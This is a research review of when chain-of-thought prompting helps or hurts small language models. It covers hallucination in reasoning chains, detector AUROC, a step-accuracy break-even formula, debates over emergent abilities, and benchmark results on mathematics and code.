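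Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, measured how often three instruction-tuned models with 7B or 8B parameters reached right answers through flawed chains. Three judge models scored each step as 1 (correct), 0.5 (partly flawed) or 0 (wrong), and Advani called a chain flawed if its average score was below 0.8. By this standard, 50% to 69% of right answers had flawed chains, depending on the model. The highest figure for a single benchmark was 84%, for Qwen 2.5 7B on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from more than one article.

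These percentages are not hallucination rates. Advani also sorted 1,000 flawed steps by hand. Under the ordinary step-by-step prompt, 60% were calculation errors, a category that included misapplied facts, 25% were fabrications and 14% were invalid inferences. The cut-off also lets longer chains pass with more serious errors. An otherwise perfect ten-step chain with one completely false step averages 0.9 and passes, while a two-step chain with one partly flawed step averages 0.75 and fails.

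The judges agreed less about steps than judges do about short answers. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.657 on a sample of 500 steps. That is respectable for a difficult task, but it leaves the exact percentages quite uncertain.

A judge can't rely much on fluency to detect hallucination in a chain. *From Small to Large* (2026) shows a smaller and a larger Qwen model answering the same medical question with equally fluent and confident explanations. The explanations differ on one anatomical fact, which determines the answer.

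Accurately identifying the false steps in a chain does not show whether they caused the answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that cut a chain short or insert a mistake. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have relied on that part of the chain. The survey also describes sorting outputs by hand into right answers with sound reasoning, right answers with unsound reasoning, and wrong answers. These categories cannot show how often a sound chain precedes a wrong answer, so a study of harm from chains also needs to separate wrong answers with sound reasoning from those with unsound reasoning.

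### Automatic detectors

Checking each step is slow, so researchers have built detectors that estimate whether an output is false. Some use token probabilities or the model's internal activity. Others prompt the model to rate its confidence, or sample several answers and check whether they agree. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen false output as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

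Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested how chains affect such detectors. They first measured the probability each model gave to each option in multiple-choice questions. The table shows how the results for Llama 3.1 8B and an 8B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 changed between direct prompting and an instruction to think step by step. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the options, so a low value means high confidence.

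| Model and benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Entropy (×100) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 97.7 | 24.0 → 6.6 | 86.0 → 77.4 |
| Llama 8B, CommonsenseQA | 90.2 → 95.0 | 26.3 → 13.5 | 79.8 → 74.7 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 80.8 → 91.6 | 46.9 → 21.4 | 80.0 → 76.1 |
| DeepSeek 8B, ARC-Challenge | 67.4 → 87.9 | 67.7 → 4.9 | 78.2 → 70.2 |
| DeepSeek 8B, CommonsenseQA | 59.3 → 72.4 | 82.6 → 5.5 | 73.1 → 68.3 |
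| DeepSeek 8B, MMLU | 54.6 → 77.4 | 80.7 → 10.6 | 71.8 → 64.2 |

The models made fewer errors with a chain but were also more confident, even when they were wrong, so a low probability was a weaker sign of an error. AUROC may also have fallen partly because the remaining errors were different. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Llama's errors fell from about 111 to 27 out of 1,172, and those 27 may have been hard to detect under any prompt.

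The main experiment covered four models: these two, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B. Three CoT instructions told the models to think step by step, to identify subproblems first, or to reason in several steps with as many basic operations as possible in each. The tasks were answering factual questions from three datasets (HaluEval, PopQA and TriviaQA) and summarizing news from a fourth. Cheng and colleagues labelled outputs as correct or false in two ways, by matching text and by comparing meaning, and tried eight detectors. AUROC fell in 440 of the 768 combinations of model, instruction, dataset, labelling method and detector.

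AUROC fell in 57% of the 768 combinations, compared with the roughly half expected if chains had no overall effect. The combinations share models, questions and outputs, so they are not independent tests. The average effect was modest, but it differed between detectors. Across the four tasks, AUROC fell in 68 of 96 combinations for a detector that prompts the model to check whether its sampled answers support a statement. It fell in 48 of 96 for EigenScore, which measures how much the meanings of repeated answers vary, and in only 41 of 96 for a detector based on attention, which is how the model weights different parts of the text.

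Stated confidence was among the signals that became least reliable with chain-of-thought prompting. On PopQA, with answers compared by meaning, its AUROC for Llama 8B fell from 80.0% to 64.9%. In one example, a model named the wrong film as Walter Matthau's first. After a chain containing references to "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling was more useful here because the right film, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 samples.

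Cheng and colleagues also concluded that chains reduce how often models hallucinate, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on how answers are labelled. For Llama 8B on HaluEval, the step-by-step instruction raised the share of correct answers by 6.3 points when Cheng and colleagues labelled answers by matching text, and by 37.5 points when they compared meaning. On TriviaQA, one method showed a rise of 2.2 points and the other a fall of 0.4.

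On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the distilled DeepSeek model's truthfulness score fell from 56.2% to 21.2% with chain-of-thought prompting. Llama 8B's score hardly changed, and Mistral's rose by 2.2 points. Another fine-tuned 8B model assigned these scores, so its errors could account for part of the fall.

More recent detectors try to use the chain selectively. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) found that adding the whole chain doesn't reliably help detection, and got better results by filtering out uninformative steps. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) points out that most detectors give one score for the entire chain, so they cannot locate the first false step. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) scored steps separately and found that early hallucinations leave only weak signals. This limitation is serious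 because an early false step can affect everything after it.

### Unstable recall of known facts

Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, studied repeated answers without CoT prompting. They used ten base models with 7B to 32B parameters and 200 questions about events in 2020 and 2022, such as who won Wimbledon. Each model answered each question 150 times, producing 300,000 answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each answer as correct, hallucinated or admitting ignorance.

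Ricco and colleagues turned each answer into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Correct answers to a question tended to form a tighter cluster than false ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily. The average distance between a correct and a false answer was only 1.13 times the average distance within the groups. When the researchers measured distance along the single direction that best separated the groups, the ratio rose to 7.26. With 384 dimensions and at most 150 answers, some direction will separate almost any two groups, so tests on answers that weren't used to find the direction are better evidence.

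In those tests, a classifier using this direction labelled 87.2% of answers correctly. Its F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, was 90.7%. About 30 to 50 labelled answers were enough for most of that performance, but each model and question needed its own set. On average, 80.9% of the answers were hallucinated, so labelling every answer as hallucinated would be right about 81% of the time. For Mistral 7B, that rule would label 87.6% of answers correctly, slightly more than the classifier's 86.8%.

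Ricco and colleagues attribute these hallucinations mainly to unstable retrieval from the model's parameters. They argue that a model that sometimes answers a question correctly must have the fact but sometimes fail to recall it. But before the analysis, they excluded questions with fewer than five correct or fewer than five false answers, about 22% of the total, which removed the cases where a model plainly lacked the fact. A model could also pass this filter by guessing. One question asks which country won rugby's Six Nations Championship, and random guesses among the six teams would be right about 25 times in 150.

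The labels are less certain than SimpleQA's because the judge had no reference answer. It matched human labels on 87.9% of 1,000 checked answers. The judge was also told to count replies that didn't answer the question as hallucinations, and the models had been told to give extensive answers with added details. Some of the 80.9% may therefore be off-topic replies, or correct answers with a false detail.

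The study still shows how much answers can vary when the prompt stays the same. If a model gets a question right 20% of the time, the first of two direct attempts will be right and the second wrong 16% of the time. A researcher who compared one direct answer with one answer after a chain could mistake this variation for harm from the chain.

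## How a written chain produces a wrong answer

Chance variation explains some of the answers that go from right to wrong when a model writes a chain. The chain itself can also cause wrong answers, because each step is another opportunity for a mistake and later steps build on earlier ones.

### Step accuracy and the break-even point

Suppose a question takes k steps and a model gets each step right with probability p. Assume that the steps are independent and that any mistake ruins the answer. The model then reaches a right answer with probability pᵏ. If its direct accuracy is d, writing the chain helps only when pᵏ is greater than d, or in other words when

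p > d^(1/k)

A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will answer a five-step question correctly 17% of the time. With 90% step accuracy, that rises to 59%, and with 98%, to 90%. If the model answers 20% of such questions correctly without writing out the steps, its step accuracy must exceed about 72% for the chain to help. Writing out the steps would therefore lower the score of a model with 70% step accuracy by 3 percentage points and raise that of a model with 90% by 39.

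The break-even point depends on the task as well as the model. The table gives the step accuracy above which a chain helps.

| Direct accuracy | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 60% | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Questions with more steps are usually harder to answer directly, so d tends to fall as k rises. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models look up several numbers in a list and give only their sum. Without a chain, neither Qwen3 32B nor the 670B DeepSeek-V3 could sum more than six numbers with 80% accuracy. On long questions, then, a chain can often be more accurate than a direct answer even if its own accuracy is low.

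A written chain can improve accuracy much less on one-step questions than on multi-step ones. In the 2022 tests, a chain slightly lowered PaLM 62B's accuracy on one-operation problems, to 85.6%, but greatly raised it on multi-step problems, to 73.7%. If the multi-step problems took two operations each, a step accuracy of 85.6% would predict 73.3% (0.856 squared). The formula is crude, so the close match is probably partly coincidence, but it explains how a chain can make the same model worse on easy problems and better on harder ones.

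The formula also explains how a steady improvement can look like a jump. If five models of increasing size had step accuracies of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, their accuracy on five-step questions would be 3%, 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. If all five had a direct accuracy of 20%, only the last two would gain from a chain. With the same direct accuracy, all five would gain on two-step questions and only the last would gain on ten-step questions, so a researcher could find three different size thresholds for the same models.

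Small improvements in step accuracy matter even more when accuracy is already high. Sinha and colleagues use the formula to calculate the length of task a model can complete half the time, which is ln 0.5 / ln p steps at a step accuracy of p. That is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 34 at 98% and 69 at 99%.

### Apparent jumps in ability

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used the same mathematics to question the emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues described in 2022. They argued that many of the sudden improvements came from how researchers scored the answers.

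Their argument starts from the loss per token, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gives the correct token. In many experiments this loss falls smoothly as models grow, but a benchmark that requires an exact answer gives credit only if every token is right. The next table applies their formulas to a five-token answer, with the loss halving from each row to the next.

| Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Expected wrong tokens | Chance that all five are right |
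|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the start, but exact-match accuracy stays near zero for the first two rows and then climbs quickly. On a test of 100 questions, the first model would almost certainly score zero, so it would look unable to do the task.

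Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, from 350M to 175B parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size when the answers had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

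The researchers then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had identified there by hand appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit when the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise, so a model's score can jump even when the answer is one token long. The jumps that LaMDA models showed under this metric disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities.

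Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that emergent abilities never occur, and they acknowledged that errors on different tokens are not independent. None of their tests compared chain-of-thought with direct prompting. Their argument makes a sudden rise in CoT gain weaker evidence of a new ability, but someone who needs the right final answer is still worse off with the chain below the break-even point.

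Other researchers dispute how much the choice of metric explains. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* criticizes the cut-off in part of the BIG-Bench analysis as very strict. A result counted as emergent only if it scored above 100 on a measure of sharpness.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters on the same mixture of text and tested them repeatedly during training. On four benchmarks, including GSM8K with chain-of-thought examples, all three sizes stayed at chance level until their training loss fell to about 2.2, and then their accuracy rose. At the same loss, models of different sizes did about equally well.

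Du and colleagues also scored two of the benchmarks, both sets of exam questions, by the probability the model gave to the right option. The turning point remained, so the choice of metric cannot explain it. They did not repeat this check on GSM8K, so the turning point for math problems could still be partly an effect of exact-match scoring. Either way, they found a threshold in training loss. A smaller model can reach a given loss by training on more text, so this result does not support a fixed parameter threshold.

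Even models of the same size can fall on different sides of a jump in performance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models trained on addition from different random starting points. The researchers scored each model by its largest loss on any token, a continuous metric, and the results still fell into two clusters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all.

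### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that any mistake ruins the answer, which is often untrue. Advani found that at least half of the right answers from 7B and 8B models followed flawed chains. A model can also correct its own mistakes. If a model with 70% step accuracy corrected half of its mistakes, its effective step accuracy would be 85%, and its accuracy on five-step questions would rise from 17% to 44%.

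Errors are also not independent, partly because some questions are easier than others. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of the questions and 40% of the steps right on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 70%. If errors were independent, it would answer 17% of five-step questions correctly, but it answers about half of them correctly. Estimating a model's accuracy on whole chains from its average step accuracy can therefore give a figure that is much too low.

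The steps within a question can also differ in difficulty. Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, model a chain as a Markov process, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and the rule for that step. They ask how many examples a learner needs to find the most likely final answer if it counts outcomes and picks the most common one. Direct examples show only the starting state and the final answer, while CoT examples also show the states in between.

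If every step follows the same rule, each chain-of-thought example demonstrates that rule several times, so with enough steps the learner needs fewer examples than it would with answers alone. This advantage disappears when each step follows a different rule, because the learner has to learn each rule separately.

The number of examples needed also depends on the margin, the gap in probability between the most likely outcome and its nearest rival, and grows with one over the margin squared. In one of the paper's two-step cases, the smallest margin within a step is 0.4, but the margin for the final answer is only 0.24. On that basis alone, a learner given only answers needs nearly three times as many examples as one given the full chain. In another case, one step has a margin of 0.2, while the smallest margin for the final answer is 0.28. There the learner given the chain needs about twice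 as many examples, because it has to identify the most likely outcome of that step, which a learner given only answers can ignore.

Wang and colleagues tested whether CoT examples help small models more when both steps of a task follow the same rule. They did for DeepSeek-Math 7B, which was given between 8 and 60 examples of an artificial two-step task. They also did for Llama 3 8B on questions about the Xth-largest city in the Yth-largest state, where CoT examples helped more when both rankings used population or both used area than when one used population and the other used area.

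They also found that adding randomness to the steps increased the advantage of CoT examples. The randomness was in the examples the model learned from, and the theory measures how many examples a learner needs, not how often a model makes a fatal error. The finding therefore doesn't mean that a model benefits from its own mistakes, but it does suggest that two tasks with the same number of steps can have very different break-even points.

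Some chains revise an estimate instead of adding new pieces to a solution. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a simplified case in which a model estimates the unknown weights in a linear equation and then repeatedly applies the same learned correction. After ten steps, about a third of the error remains if each correction shrinks it by 10%, but the error grows to 2.6 times its original size if each correction enlarges it by 10%.

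In Takanami and Pehlevan's model, corrections improve the estimate only if training covered enough different tasks. For noise-free training data and twice as many examples in the prompt as unknown weights, their formula puts the boundary at 3.5 training tasks per unknown weight. Below that boundary, a longer chain eventually makes the answer worse. With too few examples in the prompt, the error can instead level off above zero. They confirmed the pattern in small attention networks but did not test language models. Their result shows that limited training data can make long chains harmful without any change in parameter count.

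### How one false statement leads to another

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) is an early demonstration of how one false statement can lead to others in ChatGPT and GPT-4. Both models are now several generations old, and neither was small, so the exact numbers are mainly of historical interest.

The researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. The models almost always answered "Yes" or "No" first and then explained the answer. When the answer was wrong, the explanation usually supported it with a false claim. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745.

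Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4 about that claim alone in a new session, and it correctly replied that 13 is not a factor of 9677. They used the term "snowballed hallucination" for a false claim that the model made but could reject when asked about it separately. They also repeated the questions with an instruction to think step by step.

| Result | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, original prompt | 60.1% | 83.4% |
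| Of these, with a claim the model later rejected | 67.4% | 87.0% |
| Wrong answers, step-by-step prompt | 9.4% | 3.9% |
| Of these, with a claim the model later rejected | 87% | 95% |

The figures in the first three rows are averages over the three sets, and those in the last row pool all the wrong answers. The step-by-step prompt prevented most of the errors because the models were no longer giving an answer too early and then justifying it. This makes the study better evidence for CoT prompting than against it, at least in large models. But an early mistake in a chain could still spread. In one chain, ChatGPT listed three flights from a city that had only two, then used the invented flight in its next step.

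This evidence has two weaknesses. First, every question in a set had the same correct answer, so a general tendency to say "No" could produce many of the errors on prime numbers. Second, when a model rejects its own claim in a new session, this shows that it could have avoided the claim, but not that its earlier wrong answer caused the claim.

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to associations between pieces of text. In this account, a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens the association with a false continuation. To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, a researcher has to change the errors and keep the rest of the task the same.

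Sinha and colleagues did this with a simple task. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each. In every turn of a conversation, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so it needed no outside knowledge or plan. Qwen3 models from 4B to 32B and Gemma 3 models from 4B to 27B gave each new total without writing any steps.

All models except the two 4B ones were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models kept the correct total for longer, but even Qwen3 32B's chance of a perfect record fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant step accuracy of 99%, that drop would have taken about 69 turns, so the accuracy of individual steps was falling as the conversation went on.

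The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Errors in the history lowered accuracy at turn 100, and more errors lowered it further. Accuracy also fell somewhat over 100 turns when the history was error-free. Models with more than 200B parameters largely avoided that decline, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

Qwen3 models in thinking mode kept about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. CoT prompting without this mode did not give the same protection, and asking models to check their own answers did not completely stop earlier errors from lowering accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the thinking models may have done better because they were trained with rewards for right answers or because the software removed their reasoning from earlier turns.

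That second possibility limits what the result shows about mistakes within a single chain. In the experiment, a model in thinking mode could ignore its old answers and start reasoning afresh. But if it makes a mistake halfway through a chain, the mistake is still there when it writes the next step.

Correlated errors like these affect the formula less than one might expect, because once a mistake has ruined the answer, later mistakes cannot ruin it further. The correlation matters most when the model could still recover, because a chain that contains one error is more likely to acquire others.

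### Invented facts and recall

A running total tests whether calculation errors spread, but the model doesn't have to recall any facts because the list of numbers supplies them. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) examined questions that depend on knowledge stored in a model's parameters. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which asks for facts such as a book's author or a person's spouse. Most of these questions need only one fact, so they require little step-by-step reasoning.

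The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B with thinking on and off. They sampled 100 answers per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k answers was right. Thinking raised this chance for all three models on both benchmarks, often by more when k was higher. For Qwen3 32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled the chance at some values of k.

Qwen3 32B, the least accurate of the three, had the largest overall benefit from thinking. Gekhman and colleagues infer that less capable models have more knowledge that they cannot easily retrieve without thinking. But they measured the benefit as a percentage of each model's score with thinking off, so the same gain in points is a larger percentage for a model with a low score. The smallest model they tested was 32B, so the trend may not continue in models under 10B.

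Further experiments, on Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, tested why thinking helps. The first replaced each chain with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the original length. Compared with thinking off, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence once helped less, so some of the benefit came from the additional computation. On SimpleQA-Verified, more filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, then performance declined.

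With real chains, the model's accuracy was 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly smaller sets of the same questions. Filler text therefore seems to provide most of the benefit when the model gives a single answer. But rows of dots did not help in the 2022 tests, perhaps because those models had no training in long reasoning.

The content of the chains mattered too, especially over many samples. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from each chain, removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking off. This recovered most of the benefit of thinking and worked considerably better than filler text of the same length. For example, with thinking off, the model got the tenth king of Nepal wrong, but it answered correctly when the prompt included its own list of the first nine kings. The researchers call this factual priming.

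Factual priming can also go wrong, since the model may invent the facts it uses. To measure this risk, Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each extracted fact with a search engine. They excluded chains that had no facts or had facts the checker couldn't verify. The table compares chains in which every fact was correct with chains that contained at least one false fact.

| Benchmark | Right answers, all facts correct | Right answers, at least one false fact |
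|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

A hard question could cause both the false fact and the wrong answer, so the researchers also compared chains for the same question. They used only questions with at least ten chains containing false facts and at least ten without, and excluded questions that the model always or never answered correctly. They then plotted each question's accuracy with false facts against its accuracy without them and fitted a line. If false facts made no difference, the slope should be about 1. It was 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

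If the line passes through zero, a slope of 0.84 means that when accuracy on a question is 50% with correct chains, it is about 42% with chains that contain a false fact. This gap is much smaller than the one in the table, so question difficulty probably accounts for much of the original gap.

Chance can also push the slope below 1, because the accuracy of the correct chains is estimated from a limited sample. If the true accuracies were spread evenly from 0 to 100% and every question had only ten correct chains, the expected slope would be about 0.83 even if false facts did no harm. Most questions probably had more than ten correct chains, which would bring the expected slope closer to 1, but noise may still explain part of the result.

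Selecting chains by their facts gave a similarly modest benefit. In a simulation, choosing only chains that stated facts raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and choosing only those whose facts were all correct raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, the corresponding figures were 56.9%, 58.4% and 59.8%. Requiring the facts to be correct accounted for 1.1 and 1.4 points of these gains. In practice, a developer would need to sample several chains and check their facts with a search engine.

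### Evidence from models under 10B

The best evidence that one error leads to another in small models comes from the running-total experiment, which included 4B models. It supports this explanation for calculation errors when the prompt supplies all the facts. None of these studies measured both step accuracy and direct accuracy for the same small model on the same questions, so the break-even formula fits the results, but nobody has tested it as a prediction.

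The claim that invented facts lead small models to wrong answers relies more on inference. Advani found that small models invent facts in their chains, but was studying chains that ended in right answers. The evidence that false facts lead to wrong answers comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The effect could be stronger in a small model, which stores fewer facts and may therefore generate more false ones. It could also be weaker if the model's answer depends little on the chain it has written. A direct test would be to insert a false fact into a small model's chain, leave everything else unchanged, and count how often a right answer becomes wrong.

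## Mathematics and code: what newer small models gain or lose

CoT prompting raises the mathematics scores of newer small models, although it would lower the scores of nearly every model now called small if the 2022 threshold still held. Kurtulush, in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested three instruction-tuned models from 2024, two of them under 10B parameters, and CoT prompting raised the mathematics scores of all three by more than 50 points. Results for code are much more mixed and include the clearest losses in small models.

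### Large gains on mathematics

The table gives each model's accuracy under direct prompting, then under CoT prompting. Kurtulush used all 164 HumanEval tasks and 800 questions from each of the other benchmarks. MATH contains competition problems, and MMLU contains exam questions in 57 subjects.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Qwen2.5 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
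| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

With chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, the 7B model scored within three points of the 32B model on GSM8K and far above the 56.9% that PaLM 540B reached in 2022. It gained more from CoT than the 32B model did because its direct-answer score was lower.

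Ariel and colleagues also compared the smallest model in each of their eight series with and without CoT prompting. CoT prompting lowered accuracy for between zero and three of the eight models, depending on the benchmark and on how they got the direct answers.

Larger models also didn't reliably gain more on GSM8K. The gain rose with size in four of the eight series when the researchers only asked for a direct answer, and in three when they forced one. Two of the larger models they tested separately, both from Mistral's third generation, show why. The 8.9B model went from 24.3% with a forced direct answer to 94.4% with a chain of thought, and the 675B model went from 56.2% to 96.8%. Both score so high with a chain that the gain mostly reflects how low each scores without one.

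Ariel and colleagues also cite two 2025 studies whose results conflict with the 2022 claim. Meincke and colleagues found that, among non-reasoning models, CoT prompting helped older and smaller ones most. Liu and colleagues found that CoT prompting harmed strong models more than it harmed Llama 3.1 8B on an artificial grammar task.

### What the direct scores measure

Kurtulush limited direct answers to 32 tokens on GSM8K, MMLU and ARC-Challenge and to 64 on MATH, but allowed 2,048 tokens for answers with a chain of thought. Without a limit on direct answers, the models would probably have reasoned in both conditions. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that among Qwen models, reasoning was hardest to suppress on GSM8K and MATH. When Ariel and colleagues didn't specify whether models should show their working, nearly every GSM8K answer ran past 16 tokens.

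A limit can also make a direct score too low. If a model starts writing out its working and hits the limit, the scoring software may find no answer or take a number from the middle of the calculation. Missing answers can't explain much of the gain, because Kurtulush excluded unreadable outputs from the accuracy figures and they made up only 0.46% of direct answers outside HumanEval. Misread numbers are harder to rule out, but Ariel and colleagues found similar scores when they forced models to answer directly, with no room for working. Their 29 models had a median score of 25.9% on GSM8K, close to Qwen 7B's 23.1%, so the low direct scores are probably real.

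The two conditions differ in what the model writes and in how much computation it does, since generating hundreds of tokens takes far more computation than generating five. Kurtulush did not try to separate the two effects. This hardly matters to someone choosing a prompt, unless there is a better way to use the same computation.

GSM8K has been public since 2021, so the models may have seen its questions during training. Kurtulush therefore repeated the test on GSM-Symbolic, which keeps the structure of GSM8K problems but changes the names and numbers. The CoT gains on this version were 65.4 points for both Qwen 7B and Llama 8B, and 59.8 for Qwen 32B, so remembered answers can't account for them. The models could still have learned from the original questions how to solve this type of problem, though that is closer to ordinary learning than to memorizing answers.

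MMLU and ARC-Challenge had no such check. If the models' training data included those questions, their direct scores would be too high, leaving little room for chain-of-thought prompting to improve them.

### Which questions benefit

The difference between mathematics and the other subjects also appears beyond these three models. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of CoT and direct prompting from 110 papers. The average gain from CoT was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.1% without CoT and 56.8% with it.

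They found the same pattern when they ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. On MMLU, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where either the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. That would explain the small MMLU gains in Kurtulush's table, since most MMLU questions ask for a fact rather than a calculation.

In mathematics, a chain of thought helped Qwen 32B more on problems with more steps. Kurtulush sorted the GSM8K problems by how many calculations their reference solutions contain. Qwen 32B's direct accuracy fell from 54.2% on one-step problems to 18.0% on problems with four to six steps, while its accuracy with a chain fell only from 97.9% to 91.5%. If the longer problems are treated as having five steps each, the formula in the previous section gives a step accuracy of about 98%, well above the break-even point.

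A chain of thought can change answers even when the net gain in accuracy is near zero. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen 7B's answers went from wrong to right on 39 questions and from right to wrong on another 39. On MMLU, 80 went from wrong to right and 44 from right to wrong. Qwen 7B's correct-to-wrong rate was about 5% on both benchmarks. On MMLU, the rate was nearly 8% for Llama 8B and just over 3% for Qwen 32B.

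The smaller models thus lost more right answers, but some of those losses could be chance because each model answered each question only once per prompt. Invented facts could also have caused some of the losses, since MMLU and ARC-Challenge depend heavily on knowledge stored in a model's weights, but Kurtulush did not sort the errors by kind.

### Scoring faults that look like harm

An early version of *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* reported large losses from CoT prompting on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. The losses came from the scoring software, which took the first standalone letter from A to D as the model's answer. Chains often go through the options in order, and when they did, the software recorded A whatever the model concluded. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, a model that always went through the options this way would have scored about 25%,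 even if all its conclusions were right.

Kurtulush changed the software to look for the letter after the last "Answer" marker, and the losses disappeared for all three models on both benchmarks.

Another fault had the opposite effect. Some of the models' HumanEval code contained leftover control markers, which caused syntax errors when the code was run. Correcting this raised Qwen 32B's direct score from 15.9% to 62.2%, so the fault had made CoT prompting look much more helpful than it was.

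Strict rules about format can distort results just as badly. Ariel and colleagues asked models to put every final answer in a box. On BIG-Bench Hard, one model's score with a chain rose by 77.1 points once they also accepted right answers in other formats. When a 125B Qwen model answered GSM8K questions directly, it usually left out the box, and it scored 11.4% under the strict rule and 40.2% under the looser one. A researcher who used only the strict rule could have reported that chain-of-thought prompting severely hurt the first model and raised the second model's score by 85 points instead of 57.

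### Mixed results on code

Qwen 7B's loss of 28.7 points on HumanEval survived the corrections. The result is still strange, partly because the model scored 12 points higher than the 32B model when answering directly. The benchmark's 256-token limit on direct answers may have cut off some of the larger model's code. For chain-of-thought replies, the software ran the longest block of code, which could be the wrong one if the model had written several.

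Two other studies tested Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a code-specialized model of the same size and generation, and found that CoT prompting hardly changed its HumanEval score. Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Code Better*, measured 84.1% without CoT and 83.5% with it. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, measured 78.1% without it and 78.7% with it. Size alone therefore does not seem to explain the general 7B model's poor result.

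Ghoshal and colleagues did find a large loss in a smaller model. Their CoT prompt added one comment above the task, "# Think step by step before implementing". They tested it on base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which separates the effect of instruction tuning from that of size. The table gives the HumanEval results.

| Model | Direct (%) | CoT (%) | CoT gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
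| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, base | 9.8 | 23.2 | +13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 64.6 | 49.4 | −15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, base | 17.7 | 34.1 | +16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, instruction-tuned | 84.1 | 83.5 | −0.6 |
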